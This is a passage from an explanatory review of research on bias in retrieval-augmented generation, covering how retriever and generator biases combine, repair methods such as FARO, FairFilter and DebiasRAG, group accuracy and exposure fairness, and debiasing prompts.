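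The formula puts every part of the system on the same scale. A document or answer counts as +1 if it is about a woman, −1 if it is about a man, and 0 if it is about both or neither. The bias is the average over all questions, so −1 means only men, +1 means only women, and 0 means equal numbers. In politics, −1 stands for liberal and +1 for conservative. The generator's bias is the score of its answers without any documents, and the embedder's bias is the score of the top document it finds for each question. The embedder's score includes any slant in the corpus, because an embedder can only retrieve what is there. The formula is:

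output bias = s × embedder bias + generator bias + noise

The sensitivity s is the share of a change in the documents that reaches the answers. The answers change as much as the documents do when s = 1 and are unaffected by them when s = 0.

Suppose a generator on its own names men in three answers out of four, which gives it a bias of −0.5. Ignoring noise, let s be 0.6. A neutral embedder, which finds documents about women and men equally often, contributes 0.6 × 0 = 0, so the output bias stays at −0.5. To bring it to zero, the embedder needs a bias of 0.5 ÷ 0.6 = +0.83, so about 92 of every 100 documents must be about women. With s = 0.3, it would need a bias of 0.5 ÷ 0.3 = +1.67, which is above the maximum of +1. Even if every document were about a woman, the output bias would still be 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. Neutral retrieval therefore can't correct a biased generator, and when the generator's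 bias is larger in magnitude than s, no embedder can bring the output bias to zero.

### Testing the formula

To test this, Kim and colleagues needed embedders with many different biases. They trained GTE-base, a small embedder with 109 million parameters, to place questions closer to documents about women than to those about men, or closer to conservative documents than to liberal ones. They varied the length and speed of training and how much of the embedder it changed, producing 60 versions for each of the two tasks. For each task, they picked 20 versions that covered the whole range of bias and connected each one to six generators from 2024: three sizes of Llama 3.1 (8B, 70B and 405B), two of Gemma 2 (9B and 27B) and Mistral 7B. Each generator received one document per question.

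Output bias rose roughly linearly with embedder bias in all six generators. For example, when asked who led a movement for civil rights and social justice, Llama 3.1 405B named Martin Luther King Jr. after the original embedder retrieved a text about him, and Rosa Parks after a retrained embedder retrieved a text about her. Sensitivity to embedder bias was high for gender in every generator, but lower and more varied for politics. A Republican text about energy policy changed Llama 3.1 8B's answer from liberal to conservative, while Gemma 2 9B kept the liberal answer. Qwen 2 7B, tested separately, had a strong liberal lean and such low sensitivity that no embedder could bring the bias in its political answers to zero.

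Kim and colleagues conclude that the best embedder is usually one with the opposite bias to the generator's. Their political results support this for some models but also show that the noise term is too large to ignore. The original embedder had a political bias of −0.43. The last two columns below are approximate because they come from a straight line through two points for each model, the output bias with the original embedder and the embedder bias that brought the output bias to zero.

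| Generator | Bias without documents | Output with original embedder | Embedder bias that gives zero | Implied s | Implied output with a neutral embedder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | −0.81 | −0.47 | 0.04 | 1.0 | −0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.85 | −0.50 | 0.40 | 0.6 | −0.24 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.81 | −0.52 | 0.53 | 0.5 | −0.29 |

Without noise, a neutral embedder would leave Llama 3.1 405B at −0.81. The line puts it at −0.04, so the "noise" is about 0.77 and nearly cancels the generator's own bias. It is also large and positive for the other two models, so it is a systematic effect rather than random error. Kim and colleagues attribute it to factors such as the quality and relevance of the documents. Another likely cause is the prompt, which told the generator to choose the best answer "based on the CONTEXT" and so reduced the influence of its own bias. A developer who calculates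 the correction from the separate biases of the generator and embedder may therefore overshoot badly. Running the whole system with several embedders and measuring the line is safer.

The sensitivity can also be much lower when a model may answer "unknown". In the BBQ experiments of Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala, replacing a purely anti-stereotyped collection with a purely stereotyped one raised the Diff-Bias of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by 13 to 14 points, or an s of only about 0.07. They warned the model in the prompt that the sentences might contain stereotypes, whereas Kim and colleagues, in their political prompt, asked it to rely on the document. The two studies also used different measures, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that sensitivity depends on the task and instructions as much as on the model.

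Properties of documents other than slant also matter. When Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala ran different retrievers on the same mixed collection, stereotyped sentences made up 46% of what BM25 retrieved and 59% of what Contriever retrieved. By the formula, bias should be higher with Contriever. But GPT-3.5's Diff-Bias was 17.41 with BM25 and 9.77 with Contriever, and BM25 also gave the higher score in three of the other four models, though by small margins.

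Kim and colleagues needed less than two hours on one graphics processor to retrain each version of the embedder, and the best versions stayed about as good at finding relevant documents. On a standard retrieval score where higher is better, the original reached 0.526, the best embedders for gender reached 0.519–0.528, and the best for politics reached 0.481–0.526. They also tried shifting each question's vector towards the word "female" or "republican" without any training. This changed the bias but lowered the retrieval score for gender to 0.380–0.419. Choosing at random among the top documents did not help, because most of the top eight leaned the same way.

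The right embedder depends on the generator, the task and probably the prompt, so one that suits one system may not suit another. Kim and colleagues found that small changes in the slant of the corpus made little difference, but they offer no way to pick the embedder without trial runs on similar questions. They also corrected gender and political bias separately, but a real system would need one embedder for both. The political labels are also unreliable. GPT-4o-mini, which judged the slant of the documents, agreed with human annotators 60% of the time, and the annotators agreed with one another only 64% of the time.

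### Several documents at once

Most systems pass more than one document to the generator. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, extend the formula by giving each position in the list its own weight:

output bias = w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + … + wₖEₖ + generator bias + noise

Here E₁ is the average slant of the documents in first place, and w₁ measures how strongly that place influences the answers. Suppose the weights for two documents are 0.5 and 0.2 and the generator's bias is −0.3. A slant of +0.6 in first place and 0 in second brings the output's slant to zero, and so does +0.2 in first place and +1 in second. Many other combinations also work, so a system can choose the one that loses the least relevance.

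Zhao and colleagues controlled the slant without retraining an embedder. They split the collection by group, retrieved candidates from both halves, and filled each position from one half with a set probability. If that probability is 0.8, the position has an expected slant of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. They tested a grid of such settings with two, three and five documents, measured the output bias each time, and fitted the weights by linear regression. Four generators from 2024 (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B) answered 200 political questions and 220 about historical figures, such as which philosopher's work had impact, Plato's or Susanne Langer's.

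The weights differed between models. Llama relied most on the documents at the top of the list in both tasks. Qwen relied evenly on all the documents in the politics task but more on later ones in the gender task. Each document counted for less as the number of documents grew, and some weights became negative with five documents in the gender task. A negative weight means a document about a woman at that position in the list made the model slightly more likely to name the man, which is hard to explain if the documents' effects simply add up.

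Zhao and colleagues estimated the formula's weights from four-fifths of the settings and used them to predict output bias in the remaining fifth. For politics, the formula explained 90–99% of the variation in output bias. For gender, it did as well with two documents but explained only 40% with five documents and Gemma.

They report that the formula predicted unseen cases in 17 of 24 combinations of model, type of bias and number of documents, but they do not define what counts as a success. Seventeen is also the number of combinations in which the actual bias fell within their target of ±0.1 after they used the formula to choose documents. Of the seven failures, three are Gemma's political results, three are gender results with five documents, and the last is Qwen on politics with two documents, where the correction overshot to +0.14.

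### Trading relevance for balance

The method that chooses the documents is called FARO. It scores every candidate for every position, then picks the arrangement with the highest total for each question:

score = relevance − (μ ÷ number of questions) × weight of the position × group of the document

The group is +1 or −1, and μ sets how strongly the system adjusts scores towards balance. With 200 questions, a position weight of 0.5 and μ = −20, a conservative document gains 20 ÷ 200 × 0.5 = 0.05 and a liberal one loses 0.05. A conservative document with a relevance of 0.80 then scores 0.85 and ranks above a liberal one with a relevance of 0.88, which scores 0.83. FARO repeats the selection for 81 values of μ between −20 and 20, then keeps the most relevant result with a predicted bias within ±0.1.

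Once μ is fixed, each question needs only its own candidates, which makes the calculation fast. A document's relevance counts the same in every position, so the system can reduce the predicted bias without losing relevance by moving a document to a more influential position before it has to replace any.

The table shows some of the results. A relevance of 1 means the system kept the most relevant of its 20 candidates, and 0 means it kept the least relevant.

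| Task, generator and number of documents | Bias with ordinary retrieval | Bias with FARO | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, Llama, 2 | −0.800 | 0.018 | 0.89 |
| Gender, Gemma, 5 | −0.418 | −0.250 | 0.97 |
| Politics, Qwen, 3 | −0.470 | 0.050 | 0.81 |
| Politics, Mistral, 5 | −0.365 | 0.080 | 0.89 |
| Politics, Gemma, 2 | −0.145 | −0.155 | 1.00 |

In the last row, the formula predicted that the most relevant documents would already give an acceptable result, so FARO kept them and the bias stayed above the limit. An error in the prediction directly affects which documents FARO chooses.

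Zhao and colleagues compared FARO with linear programming, a standard way of solving such problems. Linear programming kept slightly more relevance, but its actual bias was within ±0.1 in only 12 of the 24 combinations, and in two of the 24 it found no solution. This is probably because linear programming goes right up to the permitted limit, so a small prediction error is enough to cross it, while FARO's coarse steps often leave some slack. A developer who prefers linear programming could get the same slack by setting a stricter limit.

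Equal frequencies are a sensible goal here only because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, they built the test so that both answers to each question are equally acceptable. A lean towards one group therefore shows a preference. Most questions that people ask a hospital's or a bank's system have better and worse answers, and forcing those answers into balance would make some of them wrong. The score is also an average over the whole set, so a system that gives the liberal answer to every question about taxes and the conservative answer to every question about immigration could score zero.

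Refusals count as zero too, since they favour neither group. Without documents, Mistral refused all 220 gender questions and so scored a perfect zero for bias. With one document, it refused 0.9% of them and scored −0.782. Gemma's refusals fell from 96.8% to 14.5% with one document, so retrieval exposed a lean that refusals had hidden. Zhao and colleagues warn that a balanced score doesn't show whether a system answers enough questions, treats individuals fairly or refuses both groups equally often. They report refusal rates for ordinary retrieval but not for FARO. This leaves some doubt about Gemma's gender results in particular, because with two to five documents it still refused 43–54% of the questions before FARO changed the selection.

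### Retraining the retriever or discarding documents

FARO requires a group label for every document, and few real collections have them. Zhang, Li and colleagues propose two fixes that don't need them.

FairFT trains the retriever to favor documents that lead the generator to fair answers. For each statement in a training set, it retrieves 20 documents and measures how likely the generator is to give the fair answer with each one in the prompt. It then trains the retriever to rank the documents more closely in line with these likelihoods, without changing the generator. The likelihoods can come from the generator that will use the retriever or from another model. Zhang, Li and colleagues mostly got better results with likelihoods from the tiny Llama 3.2 1B, whose answers depend heavily on the documents and therefore show more clearly which documents make the answers less fair.

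FairFilter needs no training. It prompts the generator to identify retrieved documents that could introduce bias into the answer, and discards them. It then has the generator identify any discarded documents that are critical for answering the question, and puts those back.

The table shows results on the agreement test from the previous section, where a lower percentage is better. The documents are web pages that Contriever selected, and the FairFT results use signals from Llama 3.2 1B.

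| Generator | No retrieval | Unrepaired retrieval | FairFilter | FairFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.3% | 57.1% | 4.4% | 24.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 33.5% | 39.6% | 42.6% | 37.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.9% | 25.0% | 4.2% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.9% | 4.7% | 4.9% | 4.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 29.8% | 22.6% | 25.6% | 23.3% |

For Llama 3 8B, FairFilter removed all the harm that retrieval had caused, largely by switching retrieval off where it was dangerous. In the soul food example from the previous section, FairFilter discarded the misleading text and passed on no documents, and the model then rejected the statement as a stereotype. On factual questions, Llama 3 8B kept most of the benefit of retrieval, answering 16.1% correctly without documents, 21.4% with unfiltered documents and 21.0% with filtered ones. Retrieval had raised the accuracy of Llama 3.2 1B only from 11.2% to 11.9%, so there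 was little benefit for the filter to remove.

Zhang, Li and colleagues present FairFilter as the stronger of their two methods, but it made Mistral 7B and GPT-4o mini worse. A simple explanation for GPT-4o mini is that retrieval had made its answers fairer, so every document the filter removed took away some of that benefit. This can't explain Mistral's result, because the filter moved its score further from its score without retrieval. Mistral may be bad at identifying biased text, given that it agreed with a third of the stereotypes without any retrieved documents. The filter also failed in one case with Llama 3.2 1B, whose agreement with stereotypes rose from 16.7% to 22.6% when BM25 searched Wikipedia.

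FairFT had smaller effects. When the training signals came from Llama 3 8B itself, that model's agreement fell only from 25.0% to 24.7%, which could easily be chance. In the soul food example, the retrained retriever found a text about racial bias in crime reporting, which has nothing to do with food, and the model then labeled the statement a stereotype. FairFT seems to have trained the retriever to favor discussions of prejudice, which act as a reminder to the model. Accuracy on factual questions did not suffer.

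Checking documents for general quality does not replace checking them for fairness. Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala tested corrective retrieval, which checks whether the retrieved documents are correct and searches again if they are not. When the collection held only stereotyped sentences, the Diff-Bias of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was 24.01 with ordinary retrieval and 30.01 with corrective retrieval. The researchers had switched off the method's usual web search fallback to keep the comparison fair, so a second search could only find more stereotypes.

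### Writing counter-text

Filtering can only remove text. Chu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Debias RAG*, describe a system that writes its own documents to counter the generator's bias. DebiasRAG assumes that the developer has no fair documents, only a library of biased ones to avoid, and it works in four steps:

1. The system searches the library for the biased texts closest to the user's question.
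2. It turns them into counter-text by swapping words from a fixed list, such as gendered words and professions, and then smooths the wording.
3. It pools the counter-text with ordinary documents, if the developer has any, and drops whatever is still too similar to the biased texts.
4. It ranks the rest by a weighted sum of closeness to the question and distance from the biased texts, and passes the top few to the generator.

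The main results come from StereoSet, whose stereotype score is the percentage of cases in which a model prefers the stereotyped continuation to the anti-stereotyped one, so 50 is ideal. For GPT-2, a model from 2019, DebiasRAG moved the score from 57.60 to 49.72. For Llama 3 8B on gender, the score was 57.70 without retrieval, 58.93 with ordinary retrieval and 53.85 with DebiasRAG. With DebiasRAG, Llama also became worse at telling meaningful continuations from meaningless ones. Its score on that task fell from 99.59 to 92.15, so the combined measure of fairness and language ability barely improved, from 84.30 to 85.05.

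These gains probably overstate the effect, because Chu and colleagues also used StereoSet questions to generate biased texts for the library and tuned the ranking weights on randomly chosen StereoSet questions. The prompt may therefore contain sentences similar to the test sentences. CrowS-Pairs is a better check, and scores on it hardly changed. GPT-2 went from 41.05 to 41.38 and Llama 3 8B from 40.08 to 41.73, where 50 is again ideal.

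Chu and colleagues write that DebiasRAG beat both simple prompting and another prompt-based method on most benchmarks when tested on BB3-175B, a chatbot model that Meta released in 2022. But in their figures, DebiasRAG has little advantage over simple prompting. The table shows the percentage of bias on each of five tests.

| Method | BOLD | TG2 | APS | Regard | HBR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 19.3 | 29.0 | 34.6 | 29.7 | 79.2 |
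| Simple prompting | 17.7 | 21.3 | 20.0 | 19.5 | 72.1 |
| DebiasRAG | 17.4 | 21.2 | 20.0 | 33.9 | 96.7 |

DebiasRAG wins by 0.3 and 0.1 points on two tests and ties on a third. It does much worse on the other two, where it makes the model more biased than it was without debiasing. It is also slower. With Llama 3 8B, answers took twice as long as without retrieval, and 2.4 times as long when an ordinary corpus was added, compared with 1.2 times for ordinary retrieval.

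The sample answers leave it unclear what the method is meant to achieve. Given the sentence "My mother came into the house", Llama 3 wrote that she started cooking and cleaning. With DebiasRAG, it wrote that she started drinking beer and playing pool. This reverses the stereotype instead of avoiding it, much as the anti-stereotyped collections did in the previous section. For a sentence about a man who decides to do something himself, the original answer has him ask a friend for help with moving. The DebiasRAG answer says that he never asked anyone for help, which is arguably closer to the stereotype about men.

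### Repairs compared on the same stereotyped documents

The methods above were tested in different experiments, so their results are hard to rank. Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala compared four other methods under the same conditions, with ten stereotyped sentences in the prompt and ambiguous BBQ questions about gender.

- **Examples in the prompt:** four BBQ questions with correct answers precede the user's question.
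- **A two-stage prompt:** the model first answers a version of the question in which placeholders replace the social groups. It then answers the real question with that result as a guide and an instruction to ignore stereotypes.
- **A neutral summariser:** GPT-3.5 condenses the retrieved sentences into a short summary without subjective or stereotyped wording, and the generator reads only the summary.
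- **Direct preference optimisation (DPO):** this method trains the generator on pairs of answers of which one is marked as better, here 8,000 dialogues from a dataset about gender bias.

The table gives Diff-Bias multiplied by 100. A dash marks combinations that the researchers did not report.

| Generator | Unrepaired | Examples | Two-stage prompt | Summariser | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 14.53 | 25.20 | 0.0 | 6.38 | – |
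| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 24.01 | 21.78 | 23.0 | 18.30 | 21.68 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.99 | 13.63 | 20.44 | 9.52 | – |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 4.61 | 2.43 | 16.76 | −3.42 | 3.32 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 14.68 | – | – | – | 10.06 |

Of the three methods that need no training, only the summariser brought all four models closer to zero, reducing their average distance from 14.3 to 9.4. It also made the answers more accurate. On ambiguous questions, stereotyped sentences had lowered the models' average accuracy from 71.75% to 56.08%, and the summariser brought it back to 68.27%. On questions whose text contains the answer, it raised accuracy from 67.83% to 76.55%, above the 70.63% that the models reached without any documents. The summariser plausibly has an advantage over the other methods because it removes the slant before the generator reads anything. But the documents in this experiment were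 single sentences containing little except a stereotype. A summary of a long report could lose facts that the user needs, which the experiment did not test.

The two-stage prompt shows why a fix needs to be tested with retrieved documents. Without retrieval, it lowered the Diff-Bias of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 10.02 to 0.69. When stereotyped sentences were added to the prompt, it hardly helped that model and made both 14B models considerably worse. Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala suggest that the retrieved text overwhelms the instructions. That would explain why the prompt hardly helped the 7B model, but not why it more than tripled the bias of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

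GPT-3.5's score of 0.0 with the same prompt may not be a complete success. Its Diff-Bias on questions with a clear answer was also close to zero, at −0.60, which is the pattern of a model that always answers "unknown". Accuracy scores would show whether GPT-3.5 was doing this, but the researchers report none for the two-stage prompt.

Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala's results for DPO are weaker than they suggest when they single it out as a robust repair. Bias fell in all three models they trained, but the drop of 2.3 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is smaller than the margin of error on the unrepaired score (±4.24). The summariser did better for that model and about equally well for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, without any training of the generator.

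DPO also did little to reduce the documents' effect on the 7B model. Before training, stereotyped sentences raised its Diff-Bias by 14.0 points, from 10.02 to 24.01. After training, they raised it by 15.4 points, from 6.25 to 21.68. In the linear formula's terms, DPO reduced the generator's own bias but left its sensitivity as high as before. The other two models became slightly less sensitive, though differences of this size could be chance. The stereotyped sentences added 6.6 points instead of 9.0 for Llama 3 8B Instruct, and 5.1 instead of 7.0 for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

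## Whose questions are answered well, and whose sources are cited?

A system can be unfair even when its answers don't lean towards any group. It may answer questions about one group correctly more often than questions about another, which harms people who need information about the second group. It may also repeatedly draw on the same few sources when others are equally useful, which harms writers, publishers and companies that depend on being found. Zhao and colleagues treat both problems as separate from their aim of reranking documents to reduce slant.

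### Accuracy for different groups

In *Does RAG Introduce Unfairness in LLMs?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) wrote questions from the TREC 2022 Fair Ranking Track, a collection of Wikipedia articles with labels for topic, gender and location. Each question gives a topic and two articles and asks which article is relevant to the topic. The model can also answer "both", "neither" or "insufficient information". In the main experiments, Llama 3 8B Instruct (2024) received five Wikipedia passages per question from the dense retriever E5-base.

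Accuracy is easiest to compare when only one of the two articles is relevant. The table gives the share of correct answers, and each figure is based on 4,800 questions.

| Relevant article | No retrieval | Basic retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 48.5% | 44.2% |
| Man | 47.9% | 48.0% |
| Non-European | 48.7% | 38.2% |
| European | 36.6% | 46.1% |

For location, retrieval turned a 12-point advantage for non-European articles into an 8-point advantage for European ones. Average accuracy over the two groups fell only from 42.7% to 42.1%, so a developer who checked only the average would have missed the change. With retrieval, the model chose the wrong article in less than 2% of cases for every group, so nearly all its errors were answers of "both", "neither" or "insufficient information".

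When neither article was relevant, retrieval cut the share of correct answers from 51.9% to 21.6% on the gender questions and from 54.9% to 24.0% on the location questions. This drop resembles the loss of "unknown" answers on BBQ.

One of the more elaborate systems, SKR, first decides whether a question needs retrieval. Its accuracy was almost equal for non-European and European articles, at 42.2% and 42.0%. This may be luck rather than fairness, because SKR answers some questions with documents and some without, and the two modes have opposite accuracy gaps between the two groups, which could cancel out.

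Wu and colleagues also tested a set of BBQ questions about rich and poor people. When the text gave the answer, retrieval lowered accuracy from 88.4% to 69.9%. When the right answer was the rich group, the model wrongly named the poor group 8.1% of the time, up from 2.5% without retrieval. The opposite error stayed at 2.2%. They score this as a bias in favour of the poor, but one of the questions asks who uses drugs, and naming the poor group there reflects badly on poor people.

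### Which component matters most?

Wu and colleagues compared the parts of the system using gender questions in which both articles were relevant. They subtracted the share of accepted answers that named only the man's article from the share that named only the woman's. The difference measures preference rather than accuracy, since naming either article counted as correct.

The choice of retriever had the largest effect. BM25 shifted answers towards women, E5-base left them close to balanced, and the larger E5-large shifted them towards men. In one of the systems, E5-base ranked the women's articles higher on average, while E5-large ranked the men's higher. Compressing the documents or letting the model decide when to retrieve changed little overall. Replacing the 8B generator with Llama 3 70B shifted answers towards men.

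The order of the documents also mattered. When the researchers put both correct articles in the prompt with the man's first, answers favoured men by 13.3 points. With the woman's first, they favoured men by only 0.9 points. Always putting the woman's article first therefore came closer to balance than alternating the order, which would have left an average gap of about 7 points in men's favour.

A question's wording can also change what a retriever finds. *Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that, in tests with small language models, irrelevant demographic details in a question caused fairness violations at the retrieval stage in 28.5% of cases. Details about race did so most often, followed by sexual orientation, gender and age.

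### Who gains from retrieval?

*Who Benefits from RAG?* (Dehghan and McDonald, 2026) distinguishes equal accuracy across groups from equal improvement, where adding retrieval helps every group by the same amount. A system can't achieve both if one group starts far behind.

The study grouped Wikipedia articles by popularity, age of the topic, age of the article and first letter of the title, rather than by demographics. Each of these categories has four groups. The three datasets cover cities (159 queries), geography (144) and military history (245). Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, both from 2024, wrote an article from its title or a title from its article, with ten retrieved documents as examples. The score, ROUGE-L, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how closely the output matches the wording and word order of the original.

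Retrieval raised average scores, but it helped some groups more than others. With retrieval, the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups ranged from 0.6 to 26.1 points, and the gap in improvement between groups ranged from 1.4 to 36.7 points. When Gemma wrote geography articles, the gap between popularity groups grew from 8.3 points without retrieval to 20.8 with BM25. A person asking about an obscure place would plausibly get a worse answer. Dehghan and McDonald give the example of rural counties, which demographers study less than cities.

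They conclude that retrieval mostly widens gaps in accuracy. That holds for writing articles, but retrieval often narrowed Gemma's gaps on titles. The largest difference in improvement, 36.7 points, came from Gemma's geography titles with BM25, where the accuracy gap between popularity groups shrank from 24.8 to 13.9 points. These figures imply that a group that had trailed another by at least 22.8 points ended at least 11.9 points ahead of it. This is the worst result in the experiments when judged by equal improvement, even though it brought the groups closer to equal accuracy.

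The smaller gaps may be noise. Splitting 144 queries into four groups leaves about 36 in each, and the difference between the highest and lowest of four averages will be above zero even by chance. The alphabetical groups roughly indicate the size of this noise, because a title's first letter should hardly matter. For Gemma's geography titles without retrieval, even these groups differed by 20.7 points.

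To explain the gaps, Dehghan and McDonald measured three things for each group:

- **Exposure:** how many of the retrieved documents belong to the group.
- **Utility:** how much a single document from the group improves the answer compared with no document.
- **Attribution:** how often the answer follows from a document in the group, as judged by a separate model.

All three usually correlated positively with accuracy, but sometimes the correlation was negative. The researchers suggest that groups with poor scores before retrieval have more room to improve, even with few useful documents. Each correlation is based on only four groups, so the results can't establish which factor matters most.

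### Sharing exposure between equally useful documents

An ordinary retriever returns the same ranking each time it receives the same question. *Towards Fair RAG* (Kim and Diaz, 2025) gives the example of a question about running shoes for which four companies have relevant pages. If the prompt has room for only two companies' pages, pages from the other two never reach the model, however often people ask the question.

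Suppose documents A and B are equally useful, the prompt has room for one, and A's retrieval score is slightly higher. Over 100 identical requests, a fixed ranking puts A in the prompt every time and never B. A fair system would include each about 50 times. Kim and Diaz measure the inequality by squaring each document's share of exposure and adding the results. The fixed ranking gives 1² + 0² = 1, and the even split gives 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. They then rescale the total so that 0 is the most equal result possible and 1 the least. The even split does not lower quality, because every request still gets an equally useful document.

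The difficulty is that a real retriever doesn't know which documents are equally useful. It has only their scores, so Kim and Diaz draw documents at random with chances that depend on the score:

chance of drawing a document = exp(score^α) ÷ sum of exp(score^α) over all remaining documents

The scores are rescaled to between 1 and 2. A high α keeps the ranking almost fixed, and α = 0 makes every document equally likely. The drawback is that, at α = 0, a useless document C with a score of 1.2 is as likely as A with 1.9 or B with 1.8.

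| α | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 93% | 7% | 0% |
| 2 | 55% | 38% | 6% |
| 1 | 42% | 38% | 21% |

Lowering α from 4 to 2 gives B a much fairer share with little downside. At α = 1, A and B get nearly equal shares, but one request in five gets the useless document. *A Theoretical Framework for Risk Analysis of Stochastic Rankers* (2026) identifies this as the main danger of random rankings and proposes estimating the risk in advance.

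### What fairer ranking did to answers

Kim and Diaz combined three retrievers with four generators from Google's Flan family, released in 2022 and 2023. They tested the 12 systems on seven tasks that draw on records of a user's past activity, such as papers or news articles. For each request, they sampled 100 rankings and passed the top five documents from each to the generator. They counted a document as useful if it improved the generator's answer.

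The detailed results cover a classification task with academic papers and a writing task with news articles. Near-complete equality, with a disparity below 0.2, lowered answer quality in all 12 systems on both tasks, and 21 of these 24 drops were statistically significant. Allowing more disparity did much less harm. Of 96 comparisons at these higher levels, ten showed a statistically significant gain in quality and one showed a significant loss.

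Kim and Diaz emphasise that fairer rankings can improve answers, perhaps by replacing distracting documents or bringing in useful ones that the retriever had ranked too low. These gains deserve further testing, but about five of 96 comparisons would reach significance by chance alone. It is safer to conclude that moderate sharing seldom made answers detectably worse. Even this may not hold for ordinary search, because 31% of the documents in the news task were useful. Random draws are riskier when only a handful of documents among thousands help.

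Fairer retrieval generally led to final answers that drew on sources more evenly. However, the generators used fewer of the documents they received, probably because more of those documents were unhelpful. When only a few were useful, the answers could rely on a narrower set of sources than one would expect from the ranking.

### From the prompt to the citation

Kim and Diaz used a separate model to infer which documents supported an answer, but most readers see only the citations that the system prints. *CITECHOICE* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) studied these citations with a search agent running on GPT-5.4, a much more recent model. The agent cited 85.1% of the pages that first appeared at the top of its search results and 42.8% of those that first appeared in fifth place.

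Part of this large apparent reward for rank may arise because better pages also tend to rank higher. To separate rank from quality, Selvam and Ghosh took 113 pairs of pages that supported the same fact, swapped their order and had the model write the answer again from otherwise identical search records. The higher position raised a page's chance of being cited by only 7.9 percentage points, and in a further check on held-out cases the effect was zero. Shuffling pages that are already in the prompt may therefore do little for their authors, but random ranking can still help pages get into the prompt in the first place.

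Layout had a clearer effect. When a page had headings and lists instead of continuous prose, the answer cited it 0.50 more times on average, with a 95% interval of 0.20 to 0.84. The wording also differed slightly between the versions, so layout may not explain all of the gain. It was less clear whether layout helped a page that would otherwise not have been cited.

Models can also favour authors by race and gender when citing sources. For *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026) collected 7,964 quotations from Black and White men and women, matched for fame by the number of Google results for their names. They asked 11 models to summarise the context of each quotation, but did not ask who the author was. GPT-5.1 named nobody for 47.1% of quotations from White men and 63.9% of those from Black women.

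The researchers then added the quotation and its author's name to the prompt, as a perfect retriever would. GPT-5.1 failed to name the right author for only 3.6% of White men and 3.9% of Black women. But in a second dataset, which compared four racial groups, it still failed more often for Asian authors (12.1%) than for White authors (4.2%). Llama 4 Maverick still failed more often for Black women (25.6%) than for White men (15.1%) in the first dataset. Retrieval can thus supply a missing name, but some models still leave out authors from some groups more often than others.

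### Fair by one measure, unfair by another

Equal exposure for documents does not mean equal exposure for groups. If men wrote nine of ten equally useful documents, a ranking that gives each document equal exposure gives women a tenth of the total. Retrieval scores can lower a group's share further. *Towards FairRAG* (Tikoo, 2026) reports a small experiment with GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, using 2,400 biographies each of women and men. Women received 12.5% of the exposure with ordinary ranking and 9.4% with Kim and Diaz's random ranking, which takes no account of gender. A version that aimed to give women half the exposure reached 52.3%, but the share of people in the answers with a correct citation to the documents fell from 86.5% to 61.0%.

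Balanced retrieval doesn't guarantee balanced answers. In *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Park, Rong and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3 8B Instruct questions for which a man and a woman were both correct answers, and counted how often the model named only one. Retrieval was better at finding the woman's article on eight of nine topics, but the answers still favoured men on four topics.

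Averaged across the nine topics, the net lean was only 0.04 percentage points, because topics that favoured women cancelled out those that favoured men. The average lean regardless of direction was 1.75 points, which is still small.

Balancing the retrieved documents by gender raised the average size of the lean in the main test from 1.69 to 1.93 points, perhaps because it mostly swapped in documents about people other than the two candidates. On questions from the TREC collection, balancing lowered the average from 1.56 to 1.12. Almost a third of the documents originally retrieved for those questions were not about a person, so the improvement may have come from replacing them with more informative ones.

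Park and colleagues instead adjusted the reranker, the component that reorders retrieved documents before the best few enter the prompt. For each topic, they trained it to prefer documents that led the generator to name the neglected gender. This cut the lean in the main test from 1.69 to 0.83 points and left accuracy at about 55%. A single reranker trained for all nine topics did not help, because it pushed answers on most topics towards men, including topics that already favoured men.

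## Can instructions and structured prompts reduce bias?

A debiasing prompt is an instruction, example or sequence of questions meant to reduce bias without changing the model. People often try this first because it takes very little effort to write and can be used on a rented model whose training the developer can't change.

*Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models* (Yang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) describes two works that popularized using prompts to reduce bias. Schick and colleagues (2021) compared a model's next-word probabilities with and without a prompt about bias, and used the difference to steer it away from biased words. Ganguli and colleagues (2023) suggested that large models understand moral concepts well enough to correct themselves when prompted to. Much of the later research tests this suggestion.

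### Six kinds of prompt

- **Plain instruction:** the developer adds a sentence such as "Remove bias from your answer." A variant supplies the beginning of the answer instead: "The answer that does not contain bias about age is".
- **Balanced examples:** solved questions come before the real one. Some have answers that fit a stereotype, some have answers that contradict one, and some have the answer "unknown". One might read: "The nurse thanked the mechanic because she had fixed the car. Who is 'she'? The mechanic."
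- **Review:** the model answers as usual, and a second message tells it to remove any bias and answer again.
- **Chain of thought:** a phrase such as "Let's think step by step" makes the model write out its reasoning before it answers. Some versions also tell it to avoid stereotypes while reasoning.
- **Masking:** the model first answers a version without the social groups, such as "Person A and Person B ran a book club. Who was forgetful?" It then answers the original question.
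- **Several personas:** the model answers "as a grandfather", "as a grandson" and "as a member of the general public", compares the three answers and settles on one.

### How a short phrase made a model evasive

Yang and colleagues tested three of these methods on BBQ. The table shows their results for Mistral 7B Instruct, a small open model from 2023. The "added phrase" variant of the plain instruction begins the answer for the model, and the chain-of-thought prompt includes an instruction to avoid stereotypes.

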